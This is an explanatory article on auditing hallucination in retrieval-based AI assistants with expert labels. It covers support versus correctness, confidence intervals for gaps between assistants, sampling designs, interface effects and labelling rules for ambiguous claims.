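# Measuring hallucination in deployed AI assistants with expert-labelled samples: when a gap is real and where labels are ambiguous

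## What an expert-labelled audit estimates

An AI assistant hallucinates when it states something as fact without a basis for it. Many assistants now search the web or a private collection of documents before they answer, and link to some of what they found. A reader could follow the links and check each statement, but users of Google's AI summaries rarely do (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, *Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). In an expert-labelled audit, people who know the field read a sample of a few hundred answers, check each answer against its source documents, and record whether they support it. The auditor uses these labels to estimate how often the assistant fails across all its answers and, if the audit covers two assistants, whether one fails more often than the other.

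### How an assistant answers from documents

A deployed assistant is an AI product as its users meet it, with its own search system, settings and interface. Products that answer from documents use some form of retrieval-augmented generation. In the retrieval step, software turns the user's question into a search and selects a small number of documents by keyword or similarity of meaning. In the generation step, the product passes the question and documents to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text plausibly, which writes the answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compare this to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for lawyers. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval must rely on what it learned in training, and for a more obscure case it may give a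 realistic but wrong year. With retrieval, it can take the year from a database record.

Search in commercial assistants is more complicated than this outline. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In these products, the model determines whether to search, generates its own queries, processes the results and may search again. When ChatGPT searched, it issued about three queries per prompt, received about 43 web addresses and cited roughly one in eight of them in its answers. The retrieved sources, meaning the documents the assistant fetched or cited for a given answer, can therefore far outnumber those the reader sees.

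How often models search also varies widely. Given the same 1,000 prompts through the companies' APIs, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 634 searches to 478 when the researchers gave it GPT-5.3-chat's instructions. An auditor who tests a model without the product's instructions and search system may therefore be measuring behaviour that no user sees.

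Retrieval makes models invent claims less often but doesn't stop them, partly because the search can fail. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts checked what a conventional retrieval system returned for 200 medical questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among them. A model can then answer from its training instead, and it can do the same even when the search succeeds. Amani and colleagues could not match at least 15 to 20% of claims to any page the assistant had cited or retrieved, and they infer that these claims probably came from the model's own knowledge.

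A model can also cite the right document and still misreport it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim about SimpleQA, a set of test questions for language models. The model cited the correct paper but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, whereas SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. On research questions, web search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but in 29.5% of claims the cited material still did not support the content. These levels do not carry over to everyday use today, because *HalluHard* uses deliberately hard questions and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. The more useful finding is that search removes invented references more readily than invented details.

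A citation does not show where a statement came from. In its survey of earlier work, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether it adds a citation is separate from whether it took the statement from the cited passage. A date, figure or causal link that is missing from the source document also reads just like the rest of the answer, a problem that *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets out to address.

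### Support and correctness

A claim is supported when the retrieved sources give sufficient evidence for it, and correct when it is true, whether or not the sources support it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, labelled answers from a commercial search engine for both support and correctness, and distinguished all four combinations. In an invented example, an assistant retrieves one page, a two-year-old visitor guide to a town library, which gives 1931 as the opening year and lists entry as free. The library has since started charging for entry.

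| Claim in the answer | Support | Correctness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1931. | Supported | Correct | The guide gives this year, and the year is right. |
| Entry is free. | Supported | Incorrect | The guide is out of date. |
| The reading room has a painted ceiling. | Unsupported | Correct | The ceiling exists, but the guide does not mention it. |
| The library closes on Mondays. | Unsupported | Incorrect | The guide gives no closing day, and the library opens daily. |

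The mixed cases in the middle of the table are common in practice. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI, a legal research product, that gave the constitutional test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer relied on a real case that describes *Casey* and has not been overruled, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks a model's reasoning step by step against a given text, reports the opposite mixture. Of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right final answer, in some cases because the model had used memorised knowledge that happened to be true.

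Unsupported also differs from contradicted. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, make the point formally: a text can fail to give sufficient evidence for a claim without giving evidence against it. The guide is silent about Mondays. If it had listed Monday opening hours, it would have contradicted the claim, and the claim would be unsupported in both cases. Valjakka and colleagues then define the label for a whole answer. The answer fails on support if there exists at least one claim in it for which the sources do not give sufficient evidence. (What counts as sufficient is sometimes hard to settle, e.g. when a source gives the year a novel came out and the answer gives it as the year of writing.)

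One reason to measure support, even though users presumably want the truth, is that it is easier to label. If support depends on the retrieved text alone, a labeller can settle every claim by reading that text, which is why *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) adopts this restriction. Judging correctness may require researching the whole subject. There is also some evidence that experts agree less about correctness. In the study by Kim and colleagues, agreement among medical experts was 0.76 on whether a passage contained a required fact and 0.51 on whether a model's statement was factual, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

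The choice would matter less if support and correctness were closely correlated, but the evidence on this conflicts. Agnoli and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews for some 3,500 health questions and found practically no correlation (0.01) between how well an overview's statements were supported and its score for accuracy and completeness. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 out of 5 for factuality when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when no retrieved page did. These results are easier to reconcile than they look because Amani and colleagues scored single claims, while Agnoli and colleagues scored whole answers against lists of what physicians would want in them. Of the accuracy points the overviews lost, 89% were for missing content, which no check of support can detect. Both teams also relied on automated labels, whose mistakes can make a real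 relationship look weaker. An auditor can reasonably treat lack of support as a warning sign about a claim, but should not report the rate of unsupported answers as a rate of false ones.

### The unsupported answer rate and the gap

The unsupported answer rate is the share of answers that contain at least one claim the retrieved sources do not support. Agnoli and colleagues describe a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. The whole answer counts as unsupported, even if the rest of it is sound. Many studies instead publish the share of unsupported claims, which is a different quantity.

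Buyers and regulators care about the hallucination rate in a whole population of answers, e.g. all the answers an assistant gives to employment lawyers in a year. Nobody can label all of those, so the auditor labels a sample and uses its hallucination rate as an estimate. The estimate will usually differ from the population's true rate by chance, and this difference is called the sampling error.

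In an invented example, experts label 200 answers from each of two assistants, A and B. They find 30 unsupported answers from A, a rate of 15%, and 20 from B, a rate of 10%. The gap is the difference between the two rates in percentage points, here 5 points in B's favour. On a chart, A would appear to fail 50% more often than B.

A 95% confidence interval shows how far sampling error could plausibly have moved a result. The auditor computes this range from the sample, using a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 audits repeated with fresh samples. The separate intervals are about 10% to 20% for A and about 6% to 14% for B.

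The gap needs an interval of its own. The variance of a sample rate is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n the number of answers:

- for A, 0.15 × 0.85 / 200 = 0.00064;
- for B, 0.10 × 0.90 / 200 = 0.00045.

If the two samples are independent, their variances add. The square root of the sum, about 0.033 (3.3 points), is the standard error of the gap, or the typical size of its sampling error. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured 5 points, from about −1.5 to 11.5 points.

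Because this range includes zero, the audit has not established that A is worse than B. The range runs from B being slightly worse to A's rate being more than 11 points higher. If both assistants had a true rate of 12.5%, two samples of this size would still differ by 5 points or more, in either direction, in about 15% of audits. But the audit has not shown that the assistants are equally good either, since a gap of 10 points would also fit the data. The number of additional answers needed to tell whether they differ depends on the size of the gap and the design of the audit.

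Checking only whether the separate intervals for A and B overlap can mislead, because they can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero. If the experts had found 34 unsupported answers from A instead of 30, A's interval (about 12% to 22%) would still overlap with B's, but the interval for the gap would run from 0.3 to 13.7 points.

### What else can produce or hide a gap

Three things can create a gap between equally good assistants or hide a gap between unequal ones: chance, the choice of answers for the sample, and the way the experts label them. The kind of confidence interval described above accounts only for chance.

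The choice of questions can shift a rate. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, before correction for labelling mistakes, the share of cited statements with support fell from 52.2% on the least demanding health questions to 46.3% on the most demanding. If A's sample held more of the demanding questions than B's, A could look worse even if the two were equally reliable. A larger sample with the same imbalance would make the false gap look more certain.

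Labelling can move a rate much further. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the Reddit Answers search tool, two automated checkers labelled the same 2,000 claims. One marked 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%, a difference due entirely to the labels. Human experts also make mistakes. If the experts had wrongly marked five of A's supported answers as unsupported, the true gap between A and B in the sample would be 2.5 points. If they had overlooked ten unsupported answers from A, the true gap would be 10 points, and accurate labels would have established that gap.

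Some published intervals allow for labelling mistakes, and they can be wide. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the statements with a checkable citation had support, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. If the 12,175 statements they labelled automatically were independent, the uncorrected rate would be precise to within about one point. Most of the interval's width comes from correcting the automated labels using 100 statements labelled by hand.

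### Why experts do the labelling

Non-specialists can check statements against some sources. The coders who labelled those 100 statements had no clinical training, and they may not have needed it to judge whether a consumer health page contains a piece of advice. To assess the medical accuracy of the answers, the same team used an automated grader that earlier researchers had checked against physicians.

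A lay checker can miss errors in how an AI assistant uses legal sources. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues examined, Lexis+ AI presented a California decision on vehicle searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it. *Lopez* is a real case that discusses *Arturo D.*, so a lay checker who followed the link might well have passed the answer. Other errors in the study came from confusing a court's holding with a party's argument, a distinction that lawyers learn to make and that a search for matching words will miss. Magesh and colleagues therefore scored every answer by hand, which they describe as expensive and time-consuming.

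Labelling is also slow when it involves scientific papers. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label the claims in ten answers to research questions, about 120 in all. This took around ten hours because the labellers first had to understand the papers. At that pace, labelling 200 answers from each of two assistants would take about 400 hours.

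## Choosing the questions, the sources and the unit of judgement

Expert labelling is slow, so before it starts an auditor should decide which questions to ask the assistant, what to save with each answer, and what to count as one failure.

### Where the questions come from

An auditor who wants the failure rate in everyday use would ideally draw answers at random from the assistant's own traffic, each with the same chance of selection. The failure rate in the sample then estimates the rate for that assistant's users during the weeks sampled. Usually only the company that runs the assistant can do this, because it holds the logs.

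A random sample of traffic contains few rare questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting. A random sample of 400 US conversations would contain about two. On Election Day the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), so a sample of the same size drawn that day would contain 20 or more. If the assistant handles voting questions worse than others, its overall hallucination rate would rise that week without any change in the product.

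Outsiders without access to an assistant's logs need another source of real questions. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, started from a public collection of one million real conversations from 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, and removed very short and very long questions. They then grouped the rest by topic, dropped topics such as story and code writing, and took the 400 conversations nearest the centres of the remaining groups, in proportion to each group's size. Their labellers found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers. That rate is out of date, and it applies only to short English conversations on common topics. The sample also leaves out unusual questions, on which assistants may well do worse.

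Search data is another substitute. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Trending searches follow the news, and 51.4% of these concerned sports and 0.5% concerned health. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of the searches. Searches phrased as questions made up 8% of all searches but 36% of those with an overview. A random sample of searches and a random sample of overviews would therefore represent different populations.

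Experts can also write the questions themselves to cover what they consider important. For the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, researchers collected 300 answers to 100 questions about the 2024 UK general election. Applying a rate from such a list to election questions in general requires an argument that the list resembles what voters ask. Questions generated from documents have a related weakness. The ODI, a British institute that works on open data, built a benchmark of over 22,000 questions and answers from government pages on GOV.UK. Each question presumably has an answer on one of those pages, but users also ask things that no page answers.

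Some studies use a mixed design. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI products by the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took the exact wording of their prompts from Google's top autocomplete searches and applied it to every candidate in 63 close races. The wording comes from real searches, but people may type different things into a chatbot than into a search box, and the races were chosen because they were close, not because many users ask about them.

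Finally, an auditor can choose questions because they are likely to produce errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online, and several models repeated the misinformation. This is an efficient way to collect failures to study. If an assistant fails on 2% of ordinary questions, 200 labelled answers will contain about four failures. If it fails on 30% of the chosen questions, the same number of answers will contain about 60. But the 30% applies only to the chosen questions, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the assistant's hallucination rate.

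### Reweighting a stratified sample

Stratified sampling lets an auditor study difficult questions closely and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The auditor divides the traffic into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. With two strata, the overall rate is W₁p₁ + W₂p₂, where W is a stratum's share of the traffic and p is its failure rate.

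In an invented example, 90% of the questions put to two legal assistants are routine and 10% concern law that changed in the past year. Experts label 100 answers of each kind from each assistant.

| Assistant | Routine: unsupported | Recent law: unsupported | Pooled sample | Reweighted to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| B | 12 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 16.0% | 12.8% |

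A's pooled figure is 38 failures in 200 answers, or 19%. Questions about recent law make up half of that sample but only a tenth of the traffic. Reweighting by traffic gives 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%. It also reverses the order of the assistants, so that A is worse in the pooled sample but better in ordinary use. Samples this small would not establish either gap, but the same reversal could occur in samples of any size. For a firm that mostly asks about recent law, the recent-law column is more useful than the traffic-weighted figure.

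Oversampling the rare stratum makes the overall rate less precise. The variance of the reweighted rate is the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the strata, which gives A a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with about 2.1 points for a simple random sample of 200 answers. But the simple random sample would include only about 20 questions on recent law, and the standard error for those would be about 10 points instead of 4.6.

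Xu and colleagues used the same arithmetic to check their automated labels. They drew 20 verdicts from each of five label categories, and the human labels agreed with 98 of the 100. Both disagreements fell in the two categories for supported claims, which together make up 89% of all verdicts, so reweighting lowered the accuracy from 98% to 95.6%.

The method needs a random draw within each stratum and a reasonable estimate of each stratum's share of the traffic. If the auditor picked questions because an assistant had already failed on them, no weighting can turn the result into a hallucination rate for ordinary use.

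### What to save with each answer

An expert may label an answer weeks after the assistant wrote it, and a second expert may review the label later still. Both need the evidence as it stood at the time. For each question, the auditor should save:

- the exact wording of the question and the complete answer, with its links;
- the text of every source that the assistant cited, and of any other retrieved source that the product reveals;
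- the product, the model version (if the company discloses it), and the date and time;
- the interface, e.g. the website, the phone app or a developer connection;
- the settings, including language, location, whether search was on, and any memory of earlier conversations;
- refusals, error messages and empty replies.

Saving only the link to a source is not enough, because the page may change before its text is collected. Xu and colleagues collected the cited pages separately from the overviews, often hours or days later. By then weather pages showed new temperatures, and the automated checker marked the old ones as unsupported or contradicted. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48.2% of claims passed. Searches about school closures had the same problem. When the team removed them from the jobs and education category, the share of supported claims in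 that category rose from 76.9% to 87.7%.

Missing sources have a similar effect. The team did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which accounted for about 14% of the citations. Many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the overall unsupported rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is an extreme assumption, but the uncertainty from the missing pages is much larger than the sampling error for 98,020 claims.

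### Why the interface matters

Companies sell access to their models through a developer interface, or API, which lets software send questions without going through the app. This makes it much easier to collect thousands of answers, but the instructions, safeguards and search tools may differ from those in the app.

The election study drew an objection of this kind. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), McQue reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), says that on voting questions Claude's information was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. These are rates of incorrect answers, not unsupported ones, but the interface matters equally for both. Anthropic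 replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

How conclusive that is depends on how many answers were compared. If Claude had failed on a third of 200 answers from each interface, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 9 percentage points either way. A difference of that size would not close the gap between one in three and one in ten, but it could easily change Claude's position relative to Copilot. It is safest to collect answers through the interface that users have. If that is impractical for the whole sample, the auditor can put a random subset of the questions through both interfaces on the same day and publish the difference with its interval.

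The date also belongs in the record, as the companies' replies to NPR show. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Rates from October may not apply to either product in November, even if the underlying models are the same.

### Repeated runs and different days

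An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and because the search may return different pages. Two assistants might each fail on about four of 20 questions, with one failing on the same four every time and the other failing on each of the 20 about one time in five. A single run would not reveal this difference, although the second assistant's users could catch many errors by asking again. Ten runs per question would make it obvious.

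*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from Full Fact's 2026 benchmark of AI chatbots, in which the charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. For this report, its staff hand-labelled the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They scored factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some chatbots presented old figures as current or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The title describes a real but unusual problem, as clear failures of consistency occurred in "a handful of cases".

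Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers. That is plenty for tracking how its answers to those questions change, but it is still a sample of only 22 questions. An auditor who treated the answers as 1,540 independent observations would report a confidence interval that is far too narrow. For estimating an overall failure rate, adding a new question is normally more useful than repeating an old one.

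In daily runs, a chatbot may be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday because of chance, a new page in the search results or an update to the product. To separate chance from the other causes, the auditor can repeat some questions several times within an hour and again on later days.

Answers about current events change particularly fast. Xu and colleagues compared successive overviews for the same search on different days. Only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text, and 0.24% cited the same set of links. On average, the two overviews shared about 16% of the links that appeared in either, or roughly two links if each had eight. An audit that tests one assistant in early October and another at the end of the month therefore compares them on different evidence. It is better to put each question to both assistants within minutes of each other.

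### Claims, sentences and answers

An auditor can count unsupported claims, sentences or answers. If an answer has four sentences and ten claims, and only one claim, a date, lacks support, the failure rate is 10% by claim, 25% by sentence and 100% by answer.

Judging each claim separately gives the most detail, but someone has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. Xu and colleagues had a language model split each overview into single facts. Two people checked the splitting for 100 overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims broke the splitting rules, but the model had missed 273 facts. If the missed facts were supported as often as the rest, leaving them out would barely change the share of claims found unsupported. It would make the share of overviews with an unsupported claim too low, because some overviews that passed would contain an unsupported fact that nobody had checked.

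Sentences need no such splitting, and products often attach their citations to them. However, a sentence with three errors counts the same as a sentence with one, and an assistant that writes short sentences can have a lower error rate than an assistant that puts the same content into long sentences.

The answer is usually closest to what a user cares about, since one invented deadline can spoil otherwise sound advice. Its disadvantage is that long answers have more chances to fail. If each claim is unsupported with probability q, it is supported with probability 1 − q. If the claims are also independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, the probability that all k claims in an answer are supported is (1 − q)^k. The probability of at least one unsupported claim is therefore:

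1 − (1 − q)^k

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong (q = 2%), an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twenty claims has a 33% chance. Two assistants with equally reliable claims could therefore differ by 15 points because one writes longer answers, so answer length is worth checking in any comparison of products, including legal research tools. The gap is real in the sense that users of the assistant with longer answers see more answers that contain an error, but they also get more information. An auditor should publish the average number of claims per answer next to the error rate, so that readers can see how much of a gap length might explain.

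Independence is a strong assumption because errors can cluster in a few answers. When a search returns nothing useful, the model may write a whole answer from memory, and one misread date can make every claim that depends on it wrong. Clustering makes the share of answers with at least one error lower than the formula predicts. With ten claims per answer and q = 2%, that share could be as low as 2%, if every error fell in answers that were wrong throughout, or as high as 20%, if no answer had more than one error. The formula gives 18%, near the top of this range.

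Ren and colleagues labelled 400 conversations, each with two answers, and 31.4% of all answers contained a hallucination. If the two answers in a conversation failed independently, 53% of conversations would contain at least one faulty answer. The actual figure was 40.8%, because faulty answers tended to occur in the same conversations. Both answers failed in 88 conversations, while independence would predict about 39.

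### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues obtained 7,583 overviews, of which 7,491 had claims and sources they could check. These contained 98,020 claims, and 11.0% of them lacked support in the pages the overview cited. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

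The labels came from Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, rather than from experts. It compared each claim with the full text of all the collected pages. Two human annotators checked the sample of 100 verdicts described above. They confirmed all 60 "unsupported" verdicts, so the model seems to raise few false alarms when it has the right text. But only 20 of the 100 verdicts were for claims it had labelled as clearly supported, a category that holds 84.6% of all claims. A sample that small could miss a meaningful number of unsupported claims that the model labelled as clearly supported.

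If errors were independent, an 11% error rate would give an answer with five claims a 44% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The median overview has 12 claims, which raises the chance to about 75%. The team found a lower rate: every claim had support in 41.9% of overviews, so 58% contained at least one unsupported claim. Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, while the calculation uses 12 claims for every overview. Clustering of unsupported claims in the same overviews probably explains much of the rest. Some of that clustering came from the measurement itself, because an outdated copy of a weather page could make every temperature in an overview count as unsupported.

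The figure of one in nine also depends heavily on the sample. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in the health category, whereas Agnoli and colleagues found support for 56.7% in AI Overviews on health. But Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, and they counted every claim they could extract, not just statements with a checkable citation. The two teams also labelled their data differently. Because of these differences, we cannot tell from the figures whether the product improved between the studies.

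### Refusals and answers without sources

Assistants don't answer every question, and some of their answers cite no sources. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of the prompts. The remaining answers presumably had no retrieved sources for an expert to check them against.

In another invented example, an auditor asks 100 questions. The assistant refuses 10, answers 15 with factual claims but no sources, and answers 75 with sources. Nine of the 75 sourced answers contain an unsupported claim.

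| What the auditor counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers with sources | 9 / 75 | 12% |
| All answers, treating those without sources as passes | 9 / 90 | 10% |
| All answers, treating those without sources as failures | 24 / 90 | 27% |
| All questions, treating answers without sources as failures | 24 / 100 | 24% |

An answer that states facts without any sources is unsupported, so 27% is the unsupported answer rate. An auditor should still report the 15 separately, because a missing citation misleads a reader less than one that does not back the claim. A refusal makes no factual claim, so it should not count as a failure, but leaving refusals out of the denominator can distort comparisons. Gardner reports that in the election study, voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, against 14% for the same questions in English. If 10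 of every 100 questions in each language had produced a wrong answer, the wrong-answer rate per question would be 10% in both, but the rate per answer given would be 14.7% in Spanish and 11.6% in English.

For AI Overviews the choice matters even more, since most Google searches don't produce one. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of the overviews they could check, but those overviews came from only about 8% of the searches they submitted. The first figure is relevant to somebody reading an overview, and the second to somebody about to search.

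Assistants are also unlikely to refuse questions at random. An assistant that declines the hardest questions is judged on an easier set, and may appear more reliable than a competitor that attempts everything. An auditor can allow for this by comparing the two only on questions both answered, and publishing each assistant's refusal rate beside the result.

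## Where the line between supported and unsupported blurs

Experts who label answers need a shared rule for what counts as support. Most claims are easy to label under any sensible rule, but some could go either way, and there are sometimes enough of these to change an assistant's hallucination rate or reverse the ranking of two assistants.

### Five labels

Suppose an assistant retrieves one page that reads, "The ferry to the island runs daily from April to October. The crossing takes 40 minutes." A basic set of labels would apply as follows.

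| Label | Meaning | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The sources give sufficient evidence for the whole claim. | The crossing takes 40 minutes. |
| Partly supported | The sources give evidence for some of the claim but not the rest. | The ferry runs daily in June and carries cars. |
| Unsupported | The sources neither back the claim nor conflict with it. | Dogs travel free. |
| Contradicted | The sources conflict with the claim. | The crossing takes two hours. |
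| Uncited | The answer attaches no source to the claim. | The island has a lighthouse (no link). |

The unsupported answer rate includes contradicted claims. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, likewise treat both "contradicted" and "not mentioned" as unfaithful. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), labellers chose between full, partial and no support for each statement and separately marked whether the source refuted it, so a statement could be both partly supported and refuted.

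The way partial support is counted can change both the failure rate and the gap between two sets of labels. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), human judges checked 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and the first passage it cited. They found partial support in 24.5% of pairs and no support in 34.7%. The failure rate is therefore 35% if partial support counts as a pass and 59% if it counts as a failure. GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, and its rates were 18% and 54%. The gap between the human judges and GPT-4o was therefore 17 points when partial support counted as a pass and 5 points when it counted as a failure.

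Thakur and colleagues gave half credit for partial support. In a similar evaluation of AI-written reports, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) gave no credit for it, because the label does not show which part of the sentence lacks support. A partly supported claim should count as a failure in the unsupported answer rate for the same reason. Splitting a claim into smaller ones often removes the problem. For example, "the ferry runs daily in June" can be labelled supported and "it carries cars" unsupported. Splitting doesn't help when the doubt is about how strongly the answer states a single fact.

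Labellers also differ in how readily they choose "partially supported". In *SimInter* (2026), a project on simulated users for recommender systems, three annotators labelled the same 105 claims. In 32% of the pairings, one annotator chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". The strictest annotator marked only 24.8% of claims as supported. Merging the two labels gave a support rate of 94%, which stayed at 91% or more whichever annotator was left out. The merged rate is stable, but it counts claims that go beyond their evidence as supported.

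The way an audit counts uncited claims can decide which system looks better. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, compared two systems that answered 13 questions about the same 24 research papers. One system retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had written from them. An automated scorer found no support for 12.1% of the retrieval system's cited claims and 7.1% of the wiki system's. Counting uncited claims as unsupported raises the rates to 22.7% and 29.1% and reverses the order, because the wiki system left about a quarter of its claims uncited. If the product reveals the other sources it retrieved, an auditor can check the uncited claims against them.

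### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research, 2021) introduced a definition of support called "attributable to identified sources". A statement is attributable to the source passages the system provides if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to these passages, [statement]", interpreting the statement as of the time the system made it.

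The labeller first works out what the statement means in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25, the full statement is that he was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A passage showing that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album was released in November 1968 supports this, even though his age isn't in it. If the labeller cannot tell what a reply means, it fails before anyone looks at the source. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source during this step because labellers who can see it may be more forgiving of a vague answer.

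The definition relies on an imaginary typical reader and does not specify a level of confidence. Labellers differ in background knowledge and strictness, so the researchers also wrote detailed instructions. Under these instructions, all the information in the answer must be supported. Misleading wording, missing important context and slight changes of detail count as failures. The quality of the source does not matter.

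Ten kinds of boundary case follow, each with a rule that would settle it. The example passages are invented unless a source is named. Another auditor could reasonably choose different rules, but should write them down before labelling starts and apply them to both assistants.

### Inferences, combined sources and rounded numbers

A museum's page says, "We are closed on Mondays," and the assistant tells the user that they can visit on Tuesday. Most people would read the notice that way, which favors calling the claim supported. However, the page doesn't say that the museum is open on all other days, and it might close on Tuesdays in winter. A workable rule is to accept an inference only if it must be true whenever the source is true. Harrison's age passes this test, but the Tuesday visit doesn't. An example from the instructions by Rashkin and colleagues also fails, because the source says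 that the New York subway opened in 1904 and the answer says "late 1904".

Labellers who applied this rule literally would also reject some claims that few users would question. In another of their examples, an answer named an award that Ann Veneman had won, and the source listed the award but referred to her only as "she" and "veneman". Three of five annotators marked the answer as unsupported. The rulebook could let labellers use a page's title and surrounding text to identify a person.

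A conclusion that combines two sources is harder to label. For example, one document says that a law applies to firms with more than 50 employees, another says that a certain firm has 80, and the answer says that the law applies to the firm. The conclusion follows, but neither document states it. The definition by Rashkin and colleagues allows reasoning across several passages. Lawrie and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if each cited document fully supports it alone, so this claim would fail. For an audit of support, it seems fairer to accept the combination if the answer cites both documents and the step needs no outside fact. Outside facts are easy to overlook. If a source gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films and the answer gives 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, the sum is right, but the labeller has to know that those three films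 make up the trilogy.

Whether a source supports a rounded number depends on how much precision the answer claims. If a survey found that 48.7% of tenants had complained, "49%" is ordinary rounding and "about half" is a fair description. "Half" is debatable because it is close enough for conversation but reads as an exact share. "Most tenants" is wrong. A labelling rule could accept a number that matches the source when rounded to the same precision, accept a looser one if the answer says "about", and reject any rounding that crosses a threshold such as a majority.

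A labeller must find the right number in the source before applying a rounding rule. In one case, the cited table gave ratios of 1.37 and 1.38 for two definitions of the same medical outcome. The answer reported both correctly, but Cochran's scorer compared the 1.38 with the table's 1.37 and marked it as contradicted.

### Hedges, opinions and omissions

Assistants often drop hedges from their sources. For example, a paper says that a treatment "may reduce" the risk of a second stroke, and the assistant answers that it reduces the risk. This removes the possibility of no effect, which the paper left open. Some experts would ignore the difference because the topic and the direction of the effect match, and cautious wording is routine in medical papers. But a claim should be labelled unsupported if it is more certain or more general than its source.

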